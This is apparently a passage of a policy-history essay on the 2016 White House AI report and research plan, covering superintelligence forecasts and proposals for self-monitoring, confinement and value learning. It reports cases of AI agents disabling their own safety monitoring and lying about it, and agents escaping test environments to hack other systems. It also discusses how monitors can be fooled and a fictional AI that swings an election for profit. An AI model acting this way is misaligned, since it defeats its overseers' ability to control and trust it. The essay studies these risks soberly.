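OpenAI's response was the closest to those of the safety researchers. Ian Goodfellow, who wrote it with colleagues and the reporter Jack Clark, told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that building systems that understood their users' values would be important over the very long term. He said public funding could help researchers start early instead of reacting "to serious problems after they occur".

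Goodfellow wrote more about a weakness in existing systems. An attacker can make a program classify a photo of a stop sign as a yield sign by changing the photo in ways no person would notice. The attacker doesn't need access to the program, because an image that fools one system often fools others. Goodfellow explained that academics found this hard to study because funders and conferences in machine learning and security each tended to say it belonged to the other field.

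Google and its sister company X endorsed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Google researchers had helped to write, but neither company mentioned superintelligence in the excerpts MIRI chose. X called the paper's five problems the right ones to keep in mind for making "better and safer real-world products", and Google wanted solutions based on rigorous engineering. A company could support this research for purely commercial reasons.

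GoodAI, a company in Prague, told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that its mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible". It planned to teach its system small skills one at a time, so that developers would know what the system was building on and could better predict its behaviour. The company also wanted governments to invest in general AI so that they would have a share of the wealth to distribute to citizens.

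Boeing's response was the most pessimistic from any company. In it, Manuel Beltran wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", and that researchers would need training data to teach such a system to like humanity. He recalled a Fire Scout drone that went out of control over Washington in 2010, and said Boeing was looking into a separate device that would monitor an aircraft's autopilot and take over if it went wrong. He thought the same arrangement could later control other kinds of AI.

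Beltran also doubted that anyone could certify a system that learns, as panellists in Pittsburgh had suggested, because no test can prove that it will never do something wrong. He proposed testing AI systems in many randomly varied situations and then licensing them, just as governments license new drivers without proof that they will never crash.

### The doubters

The two learned societies for AI researchers thought the public misunderstood AI. In the passages MIRI excerpted, the Association for the Advancement of AI (AAAI) wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence as Bostrom had described it. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) blamed the press for quoting celebrities who were not experts. It thought exaggerated hopes were harmful too, since people who expect too much of AI may use it carelessly and then turn against it when it fails.

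Bostrom had cited a survey in which most experts expected AI to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person before 2050. That doesn't necessarily contradict AAAI, because a researcher could expect such machines and still doubt that they would quickly surpass people and escape control. The two sides were also fairly close on timing. The ACM group thought superintelligence was "decades away and might never be realized", and Bostrom wrote that AI might not threaten society on such a scale for decades.

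AAAI also asked for much of what the worried researchers wanted. It said research on making AI safer and more robust was urgent, and it wanted systems whose values matched those of their users and of society. It acknowledged that nobody knew how to build moral values into a machine. But it treated loss of control as an ordinary engineering problem, "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. Soares and Critch would have disagreed, because they expected a highly capable system to find ways around its designers' precautions.

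The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, rejected the worry altogether. It said that fears of rogue AI depended on the idea that machines could become sentient, a film plot that Soares had already set aside. A machine doesn't need to be conscious to pursue a badly chosen goal, so the Chamber's objection did not apply to his argument.

Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, was more careful. He called doomsday scenarios fit for "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs", but granted that it was unclear whether a runaway AI was possible. He argued that officials should not use alarming language about a risk that nobody could quantify. That advice is reasonable, though a risk that nobody can quantify could still be large. Hagemann also cited OpenAI as proof that the private sector was already thinking about these questions, but OpenAI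 was itself asking for public money to work on them.

Some individual sceptics also wanted safety research. Terry Bollinger told the Office of Science and Technology Policy that existing AI systems lacked the attention span to plot anything. But he thought simple testing was not enough for systems that keep learning, and that finding ways to keep them safe and ethical was as urgent as making machines smarter. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at Santa Clara University, thought speculation about superintelligence was hiding more immediate problems, such as biased policing software and people's tendency to trust machines too much. She complained that the request never mentioned ethics and asked for research grants to study it.

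### Agreement on regulation, and who broke it

The respondents most worried about AI did not ask the government to restrict it. Soares, for MIRI, recommended "against broad regulatory interventions", because experts were so uncertain about the future and AI could do so much good in the meantime. He preferred incentives for developers to cooperate, so that they would not neglect safety in a race against each other. Bostrom called regulation based on long-term concerns "extremely premature and undesirable". Critch warned that even stirring up public concern could backfire, because scientists who feel attacked may immediately decide that the problem is unimportant and then defend that view.

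Hagemann reached a similar position from the opposite side. He approvingly quoted the Future of Life Institute's view that the best way to manage AI was to speed up safety research rather than hold back the technology. AAAI also did not want false fears to curtail research.

They agreed for different reasons, however. Bostrom opposed regulation because AI systems were still too weak to threaten society, a reason that would no longer apply if they became strong. Hagemann opposed it mainly because the danger was speculative. Their agreement was about what to do in 2016 and would not necessarily last.

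Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan sent the Office of Science and Technology Policy a story set in 2032, in which a social media company tells its AI to maximise profits. The AI discovers that profits are 0.6 percent higher when one party holds the presidency, so it changes what users in five swing states see to help that party win. Toyama shared MIRI's fear of a system that pursues its goal by means nobody wanted, but he drew the opposite conclusion about policy. He proposed sorting systems by risk, with licences, training and government oversight for the riskier ones, and holding an identifiable person or company liable for what a system did. Some systems would also have to log every decision, like an aircraft's black box. He wanted the tightest regulation for systems that act on the world rather than only supply information, whether or not anyone called them AI.

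Other respondents wanted narrower rules. AAAI suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still supervise them. Patrick Winston and Gerald Sussman of MIT argued that nobody should deploy an autonomous system that could affect others' welfare unless it could give a coherent account of its reasons. People could then challenge the account, as lawyers challenge a witness, and correct the system if its reasons were bad. This requirement would have ruled out many uses of deep learning because, as Winston and Sussman noted, such programs consist of numerical weights and can't explain their decisions.

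### How much the comments mattered

In October the council's two documents recommended research on long-term safety but no policy built around superintelligence, much as MIRI and Bostrom had advised. The comments may have encouraged this, but there is little evidence that they caused it. The Subcommittee had ordered the research plan on 15 June, twelve days before the request appeared. The request also asked about research gaps, so it was bound to draw proposals for research. In the introduction to the 2016 report, the NSTC mentioned the request and its 161 responses as part of the public outreach that preceded the report, but it did not attribute its judgment on long-term risk to any respondent.

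Some respondents had other ways to reach the government. Bostrom mentioned that his group had informally advised IARPA during the past year, and both IARPA's director and Mallah had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop. If the respondents' views influenced officials, those views could have reached them in conversation as easily as in written comments.

AAAI had asked the government to create "a discipline of AI Safety Engineering" and fund research in it. The council used the same name in Recommendation 19 but did not call for the funding. This is the most suggestive overlap, but the idea had already come up at the Pittsburgh workshop, where AAAI's president was a speaker.

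## The 2016 report's judgment on superintelligence

The council's judgment on superintelligence takes up about a page of the 2016 report, between a short history of AI and an explanation of machine learning. It was formally made by the council's Committee on Technology, which reviewed and agreed with the Subcommittee's text. The committee thought general AI was at least decades away and doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. It concluded that, for the time being, the government should follow almost the same policies whether or not people were right to fear superintelligence. The committee gave some evidence for its forecast but none for the claim about policy, on which its judgment depends.

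### "At least decades"

The National Science and Technology Council saw a "broad chasm" between narrow AI and general AI. Each use of narrow AI seemed to need its own methods, so engineers could not extend a program that was good at one task to cover the rest. They had tried for decades and made little progress. According to the council, private-sector experts agreed that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", and the Committee on Technology shared that view.

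The footnote for this claim supports it poorly. In it, the council wrote that expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries from now, which is hardly a consensus, and 2030 was only 14 years away. Most of the footnote is about past mistakes. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty. Early forecasts about machine translation were also far too optimistic. The council thought people were repeating this mistake when they saw a machine do one task well and imagined that it had much broader abilities.

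This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who promised general AI soon, but a weaker reason to be sure it would come late, because experts had also underestimated progress. A page earlier, the council had noted that the pace of progress since about 2010 surprised experts. It also cited a review of fifty years of technology forecasts, whose author found that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. Yet Holdren and Smith made such a forecast in the covering letter, calling it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years, that is, by 2036.

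On page 23, the council cited a survey in which half the respondents thought general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. This is hard to reconcile with the letter, because if the chance is 50 percent by 2040, it can hardly be tiny by 2036.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups conducted in 2012 and 2013. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they thought such a machine would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely to exist. The table gives the median years for 10 and 50 percent. Its last column is a rough estimate that assumes the probability rises in a straight line between those two points.

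| Group | Invited | Replied | 10% year | 50% year | Implied chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 31% |
| Conferences on general AI | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 31% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 28% |
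| All | 549 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 41% |

For the whole sample, the sum is:

$$10 + 40 \times \frac{2036 - 2022}{2040 - 2022} \approx 41$$

Assuming a constant yearly chance between the two dates gives similar results: 43 percent for everyone and 31 percent for the most-cited researchers. Few people would call any of these chances "very unlikely". "Unlikely", the word the officials used in their December letter, fits the numbers better.

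The officials could reasonably have answered that the survey was a poor guide. Only 31 percent of the people invited replied. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on general AI, a group that Müller and Bostrom described as committed to the view that the field should return to pursuing it. This group had a much higher response rate than the others. Its median date for an even chance was 2040, the same as for the whole sample, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. The council called the respondents AI researchers and quoted 2040, the date most influenced by this group. If it had quoted the most-cited researchers instead, it would have reported 2050, which fits "at least decades" well.

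People who think the question is silly may also be less likely to answer it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades, refused and called the questionnaire biased. To check for this effect, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three then answered. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than their colleagues did, but two people are too few to conclude much from. Müller and Bostrom asked readers to treat the results with some caution, since they had wanted to learn what experts believed and had not expected well-founded predictions.

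Other surveys suggest that the answer depends heavily on who is asked and what they are asked. At the field's fiftieth-anniversary conference in 2006, only 7 percent of those who voted thought machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 25 years. Another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years, and 41 percent said never. Those answers fit the covering letter well, although "every aspect of human intelligence" is a harder test than "most human professions". Later, larger surveys were also closer to the council's view. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance by 2058, and a new group surveyed in 2019 gave the same chance by 2060.

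So "decades" was a reasonable summary of what experts thought in 2016, at least as a middle estimate, but "very unlikely" within 20 years was not. The council warned that the survey's predictions were "highly uncertain", but uncertainty about a date makes an early arrival more likely as well as a late one. A government preparing for a danger needs to know how early it might come, which the middle estimate doesn't show.

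### The intelligence explosion

After its forecast, the council discussed the idea of AI systems that design ever better successors, often called an intelligence explosion. In what it called a dystopian vision, people could no longer understand or control the resulting machines. If the machines also controlled many critical systems, people would at best have lost control of their destiny and at worst be extinct. The council said many researchers held "a more positive view", in which intelligent systems work as people's helpers and teammates and their designers make them safe and ethical.

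These predictions don't really compete. The council presented the good outcome as the opinion of one camp, but both camps wanted it. Soares and Bostrom had asked for research because they thought nobody yet knew how to make sure that machines would be helpful.

The council associated the fear with science fiction and industry leaders. It did not mention that researchers shared it, though the survey it cited had asked them about it. On average, respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an 18 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad" for humanity in the long run, explained in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe. The most-cited researchers gave 8 percent. The fear was also decades old. Müller and Bostrom quote a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, published in 1973, that included a question about machines taking over human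 affairs. About half of those who answered the question thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial.

In footnote 15, the council wrote that it was "far from certain" that explosive growth in intelligence was likely or even possible. It thought machine intelligence might just as plausibly keep increasing gradually, "even after surpassing human intelligence". Most experts in the survey also doubted a sudden jump. The median respondent put the chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions at 10 percent within two years of reaching the human level, and 75 percent within thirty. The most-cited researchers put these chances at 5 and 50 percent.

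This is a doubt about how quickly machines would become superintelligent. The footnote gives no reason to think that a machine that took thirty years to get there would be safe. Speed still matters for policy, because slow improvement would give people time to notice and fix problems, while a sudden burst would require them to do any safety work beforehand. The footnote therefore supports waiting only to the extent that the council could be confident of a slow rise, and the council claimed only that a slow rise was plausible.

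### "Little impact on current policy"

The committee stated its conclusion several times in one paragraph, at different strengths. It said that long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy", and that the right policies for the near-to-medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It added that prudence nevertheless required "some attention" to the possibility of harmful superintelligence, but that the concerns should not be "the main driver" of public policy on AI. The last claim is much weaker than the first, because a concern can have a substantial effect on policy without being its main driver.

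The council played down long-term concerns, but in the same paragraph it advised dealing with present risks while investing in research on both longer-term capabilities and "how their challenges might be managed". The 2016 report and the 2016 plan agree on this point. However, the council did not include this request in its 23 numbered recommendations. Recommendation 13 asks the government to prioritize basic and long-term AI research but does not mention safety.

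People who read the paragraph in 2016 took different things from it. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI*, published on the day of the release, quoted only the "little impact" sentence. It reported that the administration wanted long-term investment in AI and research into its ethics and security, but left out the administration's interest in research on managing the challenges of more advanced systems. MIRI quoted the whole passage and gave that research as its reason for approval.

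Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, approved for the opposite reason. In *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”*, Bundy (2017) wrote that the council "wisely ignores concerns about the Singularity", another name for the intelligence explosion, and that its report brought "a note of sanity" to an over-excited debate. He thought officials had avoided some hard questions, but he did not count superintelligence among them. They had not explained how to get reasons out of machine-learning programs that can't give any, and they had not addressed the personal data that companies like Facebook and Google collect or the unemployment that might come before society adjusted.

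MIRI and Bundy can't both have been right about what the council did. Bundy's "ignores" is too strong, since the council discussed the concerns for most of a page and asked for research on them. But the mistake was easy to make, because someone who remembered only the conclusion would have thought there was nothing to fund.

### The same-policies argument

The claim that policy should be almost the same either way is the most interesting part of the passage, because it promises to make a bitter argument unnecessary. If it is true, officials never have to decide whether Bostrom or his critics are right. The committee stated it in one sentence and moved on. With support from the sentences around it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

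1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The useful things to do about it now are to reduce the risks of present systems and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
3. Those things are worth doing even if superintelligence never becomes a danger.
4. The best policy for now is therefore almost the same whether or not the fears are justified.
5. The fears should therefore have little impact on current policy.

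The final step is sound. A doctor who would prescribe rest for either of two illnesses doesn't need to find out which one the patient has. The step doesn't depend on the danger being improbable. Even someone certain that superintelligence would be a catastrophe would have to accept it, if the best policy really were the same either way.

The report's judgment depends heavily on the claim that the right policy now is the same whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified. The claim is false if even one important measure is worth taking now only because the fears may be justified. It is also false if safety work takes so long that a government can't safely wait to start it until the danger is clearer.

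The claim was plausible for regulation in 2016. The people most worried about superintelligence had advised the White House against broad rules. Nobody knew what a dangerous system would look like, so nobody could have written a sensible law about it. The rules agencies were working on for self-driving cars and drones were worthwhile whatever happened later.

Bill Hibbard, who published the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002, proposed something that the government could start at once. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the report's remark that many people had compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

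Hibbard worried more about inequality between AI systems than about machines rebelling. Human brains are roughly equal in intelligence, but he expected artificial brains to vary in size as much as buildings and ships do. He thought the rich would buy larger ones and become richer as a result, until a few enormous AI systems were discussing policy in a language nobody else could understand. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

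A right to know would have had some use even without superintelligence. Hibbard's own example was Volkswagen, which had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software. The detection effort, however, makes sense mainly if the fears about superintelligence are justified, since no government would search the world for programs that could only play Go. There was nothing to detect in 2016, and Hibbard gave no date by which there would be, so he showed only that the best policy would eventually differ, not that it already did.

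The council's judgment is harder to defend for research. Much of what the safety researchers had asked for would be useful even if highly capable machines never arrived, since companies want software that they can verify and robots that don't knock over vases. But without such machines, there would be little point in working out how to switch off one that resists, or how two of them might bargain by simulating each other. Officials would expand that research if they knew the fears were justified and cut it if they knew the fears were groundless.

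The committee had allowed for some difference by writing "almost", and the difference in money might have been small. Even if the two imaginary officials disagreed about all of the 5 percent that Mallah wanted for safety and related work, they could have agreed on the other 95 percent. But the share of a budget in dispute is a bad measure of how much the dispute matters. Fire insurance, for example, is a small part of the cost of owning a house, but whether to buy it depends entirely on whether the house might burn down.

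The sentence can also mean that officials in 2016 had to choose one policy without knowing whether the fears were justified, so the policy would be the same whichever way things turned out. Read this way, the claim is true, but it no longer gives any reason for the fears to have little impact, because the officials would have had to weigh the chance that the fears were justified when they chose.

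### What waiting would cost

A defender of the council could accept all this and still argue that, if general AI was decades away, the government could watch for signs of it, as the council recommended, and start the specialised research when they appeared. Whether waiting is safe depends on how long the research takes and how much warning people get.

In arguing for steady funding, the council reported researchers' view that major advances in computer science had taken 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. If safety research takes as long, it will fill most of the first two "decades", and people who want it finished by 2040, the survey's date for an even chance, have to start by 2025. To finish by 2022, the survey's 10 percent date, they should have started in 2007.

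A simple model shows how the value of an early start depends on the danger and on the lead time, meaning the number of years between a clear warning and the arrival of general AI. **The numbers are for illustration only.** Suppose a complete research programme takes $L$ years and removes a share $r$ of the danger, and that each year of it does an equal part of the work. Let $p$ be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody does the research. A government that waits for a warning $w$ years ahead, where $w$ is no more than $L$, completes only $w/L$ of the programme. If general AI is at least $L$ years away, a government that starts now completes all of it. Starting now therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe by an extra

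$$p \times r \times \left(1 - \frac{w}{L}\right)$$

The table sets $L$ at the council's 15 years and $r$ at a modest 10 percent. For $p$ it uses 8 percent, the survey's average estimate for an existential catastrophe among the most-cited researchers, 18 percent, the average among all respondents, and 1 percent, for someone more sceptical. The results are in percentage points.

| Chance of catastrophe | 15 years' warning | 10 years | 5 years | None |
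|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 8% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 18% | 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.80 |

If there are 15 years of warning, starting early has no benefit, so the council's claim holds however dangerous superintelligence is. With any less warning, the benefit of starting early grows with the danger, so the right policy depends on how seriously one takes the fears.

Even a small gain could be worth far more than the research would cost. For the sceptic with ten years' warning, the gain is 0.03 percentage points, or about one chance in 3,000. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, very roughly a year of the world's output, that gain is worth about $33 billion. Achieving it would take five extra years of research, which would cost $275 million if Mallah's 5 percent came to $55 million a year.

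There are two good objections to this calculation. One is that early research may be much less useful than late research. Amodei, for example, had thought direct work on superintelligent systems was premature. If the extra years were only a tenth as productive as the model assumes, they would still be worth about twelve times their cost. But if research done before the systems exist is worthless, nothing is lost by waiting. The case for starting early therefore probably depends mainly on whether such research is useful. Critch had disagreed with Amodei's view in his comments to the White House, and neither had much evidence.

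The other objection is that a large enough imaginary loss can justify almost anything. If an official accepted this reasoning for AI, people worried about any other conceivable disaster could use it too. That is a reason to ask for some independent evidence that a danger is real before spending money on it. The leading AI researchers had provided weak evidence of this kind by putting the chance of an existential catastrophe at 8 percent.

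Müller and Bostrom concluded only that people should investigate the risks of superintelligence "before it is too late". The council gave much the same advice on research. The advice was good, but the same-policies argument does not support it. Funding the more specialised research early makes sense only if the fears have a fair chance of being justified, and the argument was supposed to make that question irrelevant.

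### The argument in late 2026

The covering letter's forecast runs until 2036 and may yet come true, but the premise that general AI is at least decades away looks much weaker than it did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI was "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". Ten years after his talk in Pittsburgh, he wanted a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, was far more pessimistic, telling the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In September 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in general (Compton, 2026, *Trump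 signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

Some policies of 2026 would still have suited the council's argument. That September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), which are sensible precautions for any powerful technology. Amodei's proposed speed limit is harder to justify without the fear of machines that improve themselves too fast. It would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next (Parekh, 2026, *AI*), while Anthropic had adopted a wait of 14 days on its own. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) went much further. It would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan the disempowerment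 of humanity, and punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in Congress, and Amodei thought that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Whether such a ban is wise depends almost entirely on whether the fears are justified, because it might prevent a catastrophe but would otherwise give up enormous benefits for nothing. The council had limited its claim to the "near-to-medium term" without defining it, and within ten years Congress was presented with a bill for which the claim was plainly false.

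## The long-term safety paragraph in the 2016 research plan

In the 2016 report, the council advised the government to fund research on managing more capable AI but did not explain what researchers should work on. The NITRD task force explained this in two sentences of the 2016 plan.

The task force organised the plan around seven strategies, which cover long-term AI research, cooperation between people and AI systems, ethical, legal and social questions, safety and security, shared data for training and testing, standards and benchmarks, and the supply of researchers. Long-term safety comes at the end of Strategy 4, on safety and security. Within a week of the release, Wright, Hager and Mynatt (2016) noted in *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference and the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* that the plan had received less press than the policy report. Fewer people therefore probably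 read the passage on long-term safety than read the council's judgment on superintelligence.

### Strategy 4

The task force wanted assurance that an AI system would operate safely, securely and under control before many people used it. It gave four reasons why this is difficult, none of which requires a superintelligent machine, and cited a 2015 presentation on the Defense Department's plans for autonomous systems. Some systems work in environments with far too many possible situations to test, so a self-driving car may meet a loose horse that its designers never considered. Systems that keep learning without supervision after their release may develop behaviour that is hard to predict, which the task force called emergent behaviour. Programmers may also give a system a goal they did not intend, known as goal misspecification, as with the company that rewarded fewer accident reports. Finally,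 performance can depend on the people involved, since one driver may take the wheel as soon as an alarm sounds while another is asleep.

The task force then asked for more investment in five areas: explainability, trust, verification and validation, security against attacks, and long-term safety. It gave some practical detail on the first four. Doctors need to know why a program recommends a treatment, but the most explainable programs are generally less accurate. People trust a vehicle's manual controls partly because they can see how the controls work and take over when they want to. For verification and validation, the task force described NASA software that detects unusual sensor readings before a part fails. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing it on a military cargo plane and almost immediately recovered ten times as much. For security, the task force described attackers who contaminate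 training data or wear prosthetics to fool face recognition, and a DARPA contest in which AI programs countered cyberattacks on their own.

For long-term safety and value alignment, the task force named no existing project.

### Ninety-three words

The long-term safety paragraph is 93 words long. In the first sentence, the task force wrote that AI systems may eventually become capable of recursive self-improvement. In the second, it called for research on four ways to keep such systems safe:

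- self-monitoring architectures, which check that a system still behaves as its designers originally intended
- confinement strategies, which prevent a system's release while people are evaluating it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
- value frameworks that are "provably resistant to self-modification"

Other passages in Strategy 4 are also short. The one on explainability has 89 words, but it covers a single need and gives an example. The long-term safety paragraph, which is shorter than the box about NASA's fault detector, covers four needs without an example or a footnote. Its request for provable resistance, which may be the hardest problem in the plan, is eight words long.

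The task force also tied all four needs to systems that modify themselves, which makes the needs sound more remote than they are. A system that never changes its own software can still escape during testing or misunderstand its user.

### The works behind the paragraph

The best clue to the paragraph's origins is a footnote near the start of Strategy 4 that cites four works on AI safety. One is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which describes five problems that can all occur in systems that never rewrite themselves. The others are a paper on research priorities, a survey of proposals for preventing an AI catastrophe, and a magazine article.

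The paper on research priorities began as an attachment to an open letter. In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. The letter followed on 11 January with over 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). More than 11,000 people eventually signed it. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommended more research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems are "robust and beneficial". It did not mention superintelligence, which may explain why people who disagreed about superintelligence could all sign. The signatories included Bostrom, Musk and Hawking, as well as Oren Etzioni, the sceptic from the Seattle workshop.

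The attached paper is much more specific. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sorts research into verification, validity, security and control, nearly the same four headings that Jason Matheny used in Pittsburgh. The task force had certainly seen this paper as well as the letter, because Strategy 3 quotes the paper's passage on deciding what good behaviour means, though it credits the open letter. The task force slightly misquoted the passage, writing "ethical dimension" where both the 2016 version and an early draft with the same title (2015) have "ethical question".

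Russell and colleagues divided their research priorities into short-term and long-term ones, and the needs in the 2016 plan resemble the long-term ones. They argued that the long-term research is worth doing now if there is a "non-negligible probability" that AI will surpass people at most cognitive tasks in the foreseeable future. They compared the research to home insurance. To show how badly experts can misjudge what technology will make possible, they noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction.

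That reasoning conflicts with the council's same-policies argument, because it makes the right budget depend on how likely such AI is. The task force asked for this kind of research and cited the paper that defends it, but did not repeat or respond to that defence.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reviewed many more proposals, including some that the task force was very unlikely to adopt, such as uploading human minds to computers. It sorted the technical proposals into external constraints, which limit what a system can do, and internal constraints, which shape what it tries to do.

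*Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) named five classes of more immediate risk, which WinBuzzer listed as bugs, cybersecurity, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared autonomy, and social and economic effects. In the Sorcerer's Apprentice class, a system follows an instruction too literally. In an earlier article, quoted in a forum post now titled *(misleading title removed)*, Dietterich and Horvitz gave the example of a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 300 mph over pedestrians. They put fears of out-of-control superintelligence in the same class, because they saw these too as cases where people fail to instruct a system correctly.

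The table shows where each need appears.

| Need in the 2016 plan | Russell and colleagues | Sotala and Yampolskiy | Dietterich and Horvitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Partly: detecting anomalies in contained systems | Partly: a system checks changes before making them | Yes |
| Confinement | Yes, as "containers" | Yes | No |
| Value learning | Yes | Yes | Partly: working out what a user means |
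| Values provably resistant to self-modification | Partly: verifying systems that modify themselves | Yes | No |

Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey is the closest match overall, and it uses the terms "confinement" and "value learning" just as the task force did. The plan's wording on self-monitoring is closest to the magazine article. These terms were common among safety researchers, so the match does not prove that the task force copied anyone. The Future of Humanity Institute's list of four topics is a less likely model, since value learning is the only one of the four that also appears in the plan's paragraph.

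### Software that writes software

The 2016 plan said recursive self-improvement might "eventually" happen. Ten years later, AI systems were writing most of the code at leading AI companies. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, October 2026) took its figure from the company's securities filing. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated, based on ratings by its own models, that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

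People still supervised the work, and Claude was mostly helping to build later models, not rewriting itself as it ran. But each of the task force's four needs applies here too, because a model that helps build its successor can pass on its faults.

### Checking a system against its original goals

A self-monitoring architecture has at least two parts, one that does the work and one that checks the first part's behavior against a record of what the designers wanted. Suppose a delivery robot's designers tell it to stay out of private gardens. The robot later rewrites its route planner to save time, and the new planner leads it through a private garden. The monitor still has the original rule, so it stops the robot or alerts a person.

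Dietterich and Horvitz suggested such monitors for situations that designers had not foreseen. In a video accompanying their *Communications of the ACM* article, "Rise of Concerns about AI", Dietterich gave the example of a medical program whose patient has a new disease. The program may be unable to diagnose the disease correctly, but a monitor could still notice that something was wrong and call a doctor.

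The task force wanted monitors to check for consistency with the designers' "original goals", which helps only if the designers described those goals well. Russell and colleagues cited a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up again. A monitor that measured the dirt collected would report excellent work. It would have to measure how clean the floor was to find the problem.

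A monitor must also be at least as hard to fool as the system it watches. Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed a proposal to solve this with a chain of AI systems. People would check a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system would check a slightly more capable one, and so on. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought building such a chain might be harder than the original problem, since a mistake anywhere in it could make the rest useless.

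By 2026 monitors were in regular use, but a monitor gives little protection if the system it watches can turn it off. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News (October 2026) reported two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation.

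### Confinement during evaluation

Confinement means limiting a system's access to the outside world. For example, engineers might test a power station's control software on a simulated station, with no connection to the real one, until they are satisfied that the software is safe.

A test that closely resembles real use reveals more about an AI system but may also give it more opportunity to do harm. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that a perfectly sealed system would be useless because nobody could observe it. Russell and colleagues suggested designing a system and its container together, so that engineers could account for the weaknesses of each.

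Sotala and Yampolskiy considered confinement a useful first line of defence against systems of limited intelligence. They wanted cheap, ready-made tools that even a team that had not planned for safety could use. They also worried that such tools would make teams overconfident, and they doubted that any confinement would hold a superintelligent machine. The task force asked for confinement only during evaluation, its most defensible use.

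Confining even less advanced AI systems has proved difficult. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted that confinement would fail for superintelligent machines, but they expected it to be useful at the stage these agents had reached. The disclosures show that it can fail at that stage too, although a few failures don't show how often it works.

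### Value learning

Russell and colleagues explained why designers might prefer not to write a system's values by hand. Nobody can turn all of the law into a formula, and even a literal translation would work badly, because lawmakers rely on people to apply the law flexibly. Value learning avoids this problem by having the system infer people's preferences from their behavior.

Suppose a navigation program has to work out whether a driver prefers speed or quiet roads. It starts by giving each a 50 percent chance. It assumes that a driver who prefers speed takes the motorway on 80 percent of trips, and that one who prefers quiet roads takes it on 30 percent, since anyone may be in a hurry. The driver then takes the quiet road twice and the motorway once.

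| What the driver prefers | Chance before | Chance of making these three trips | Chance after |
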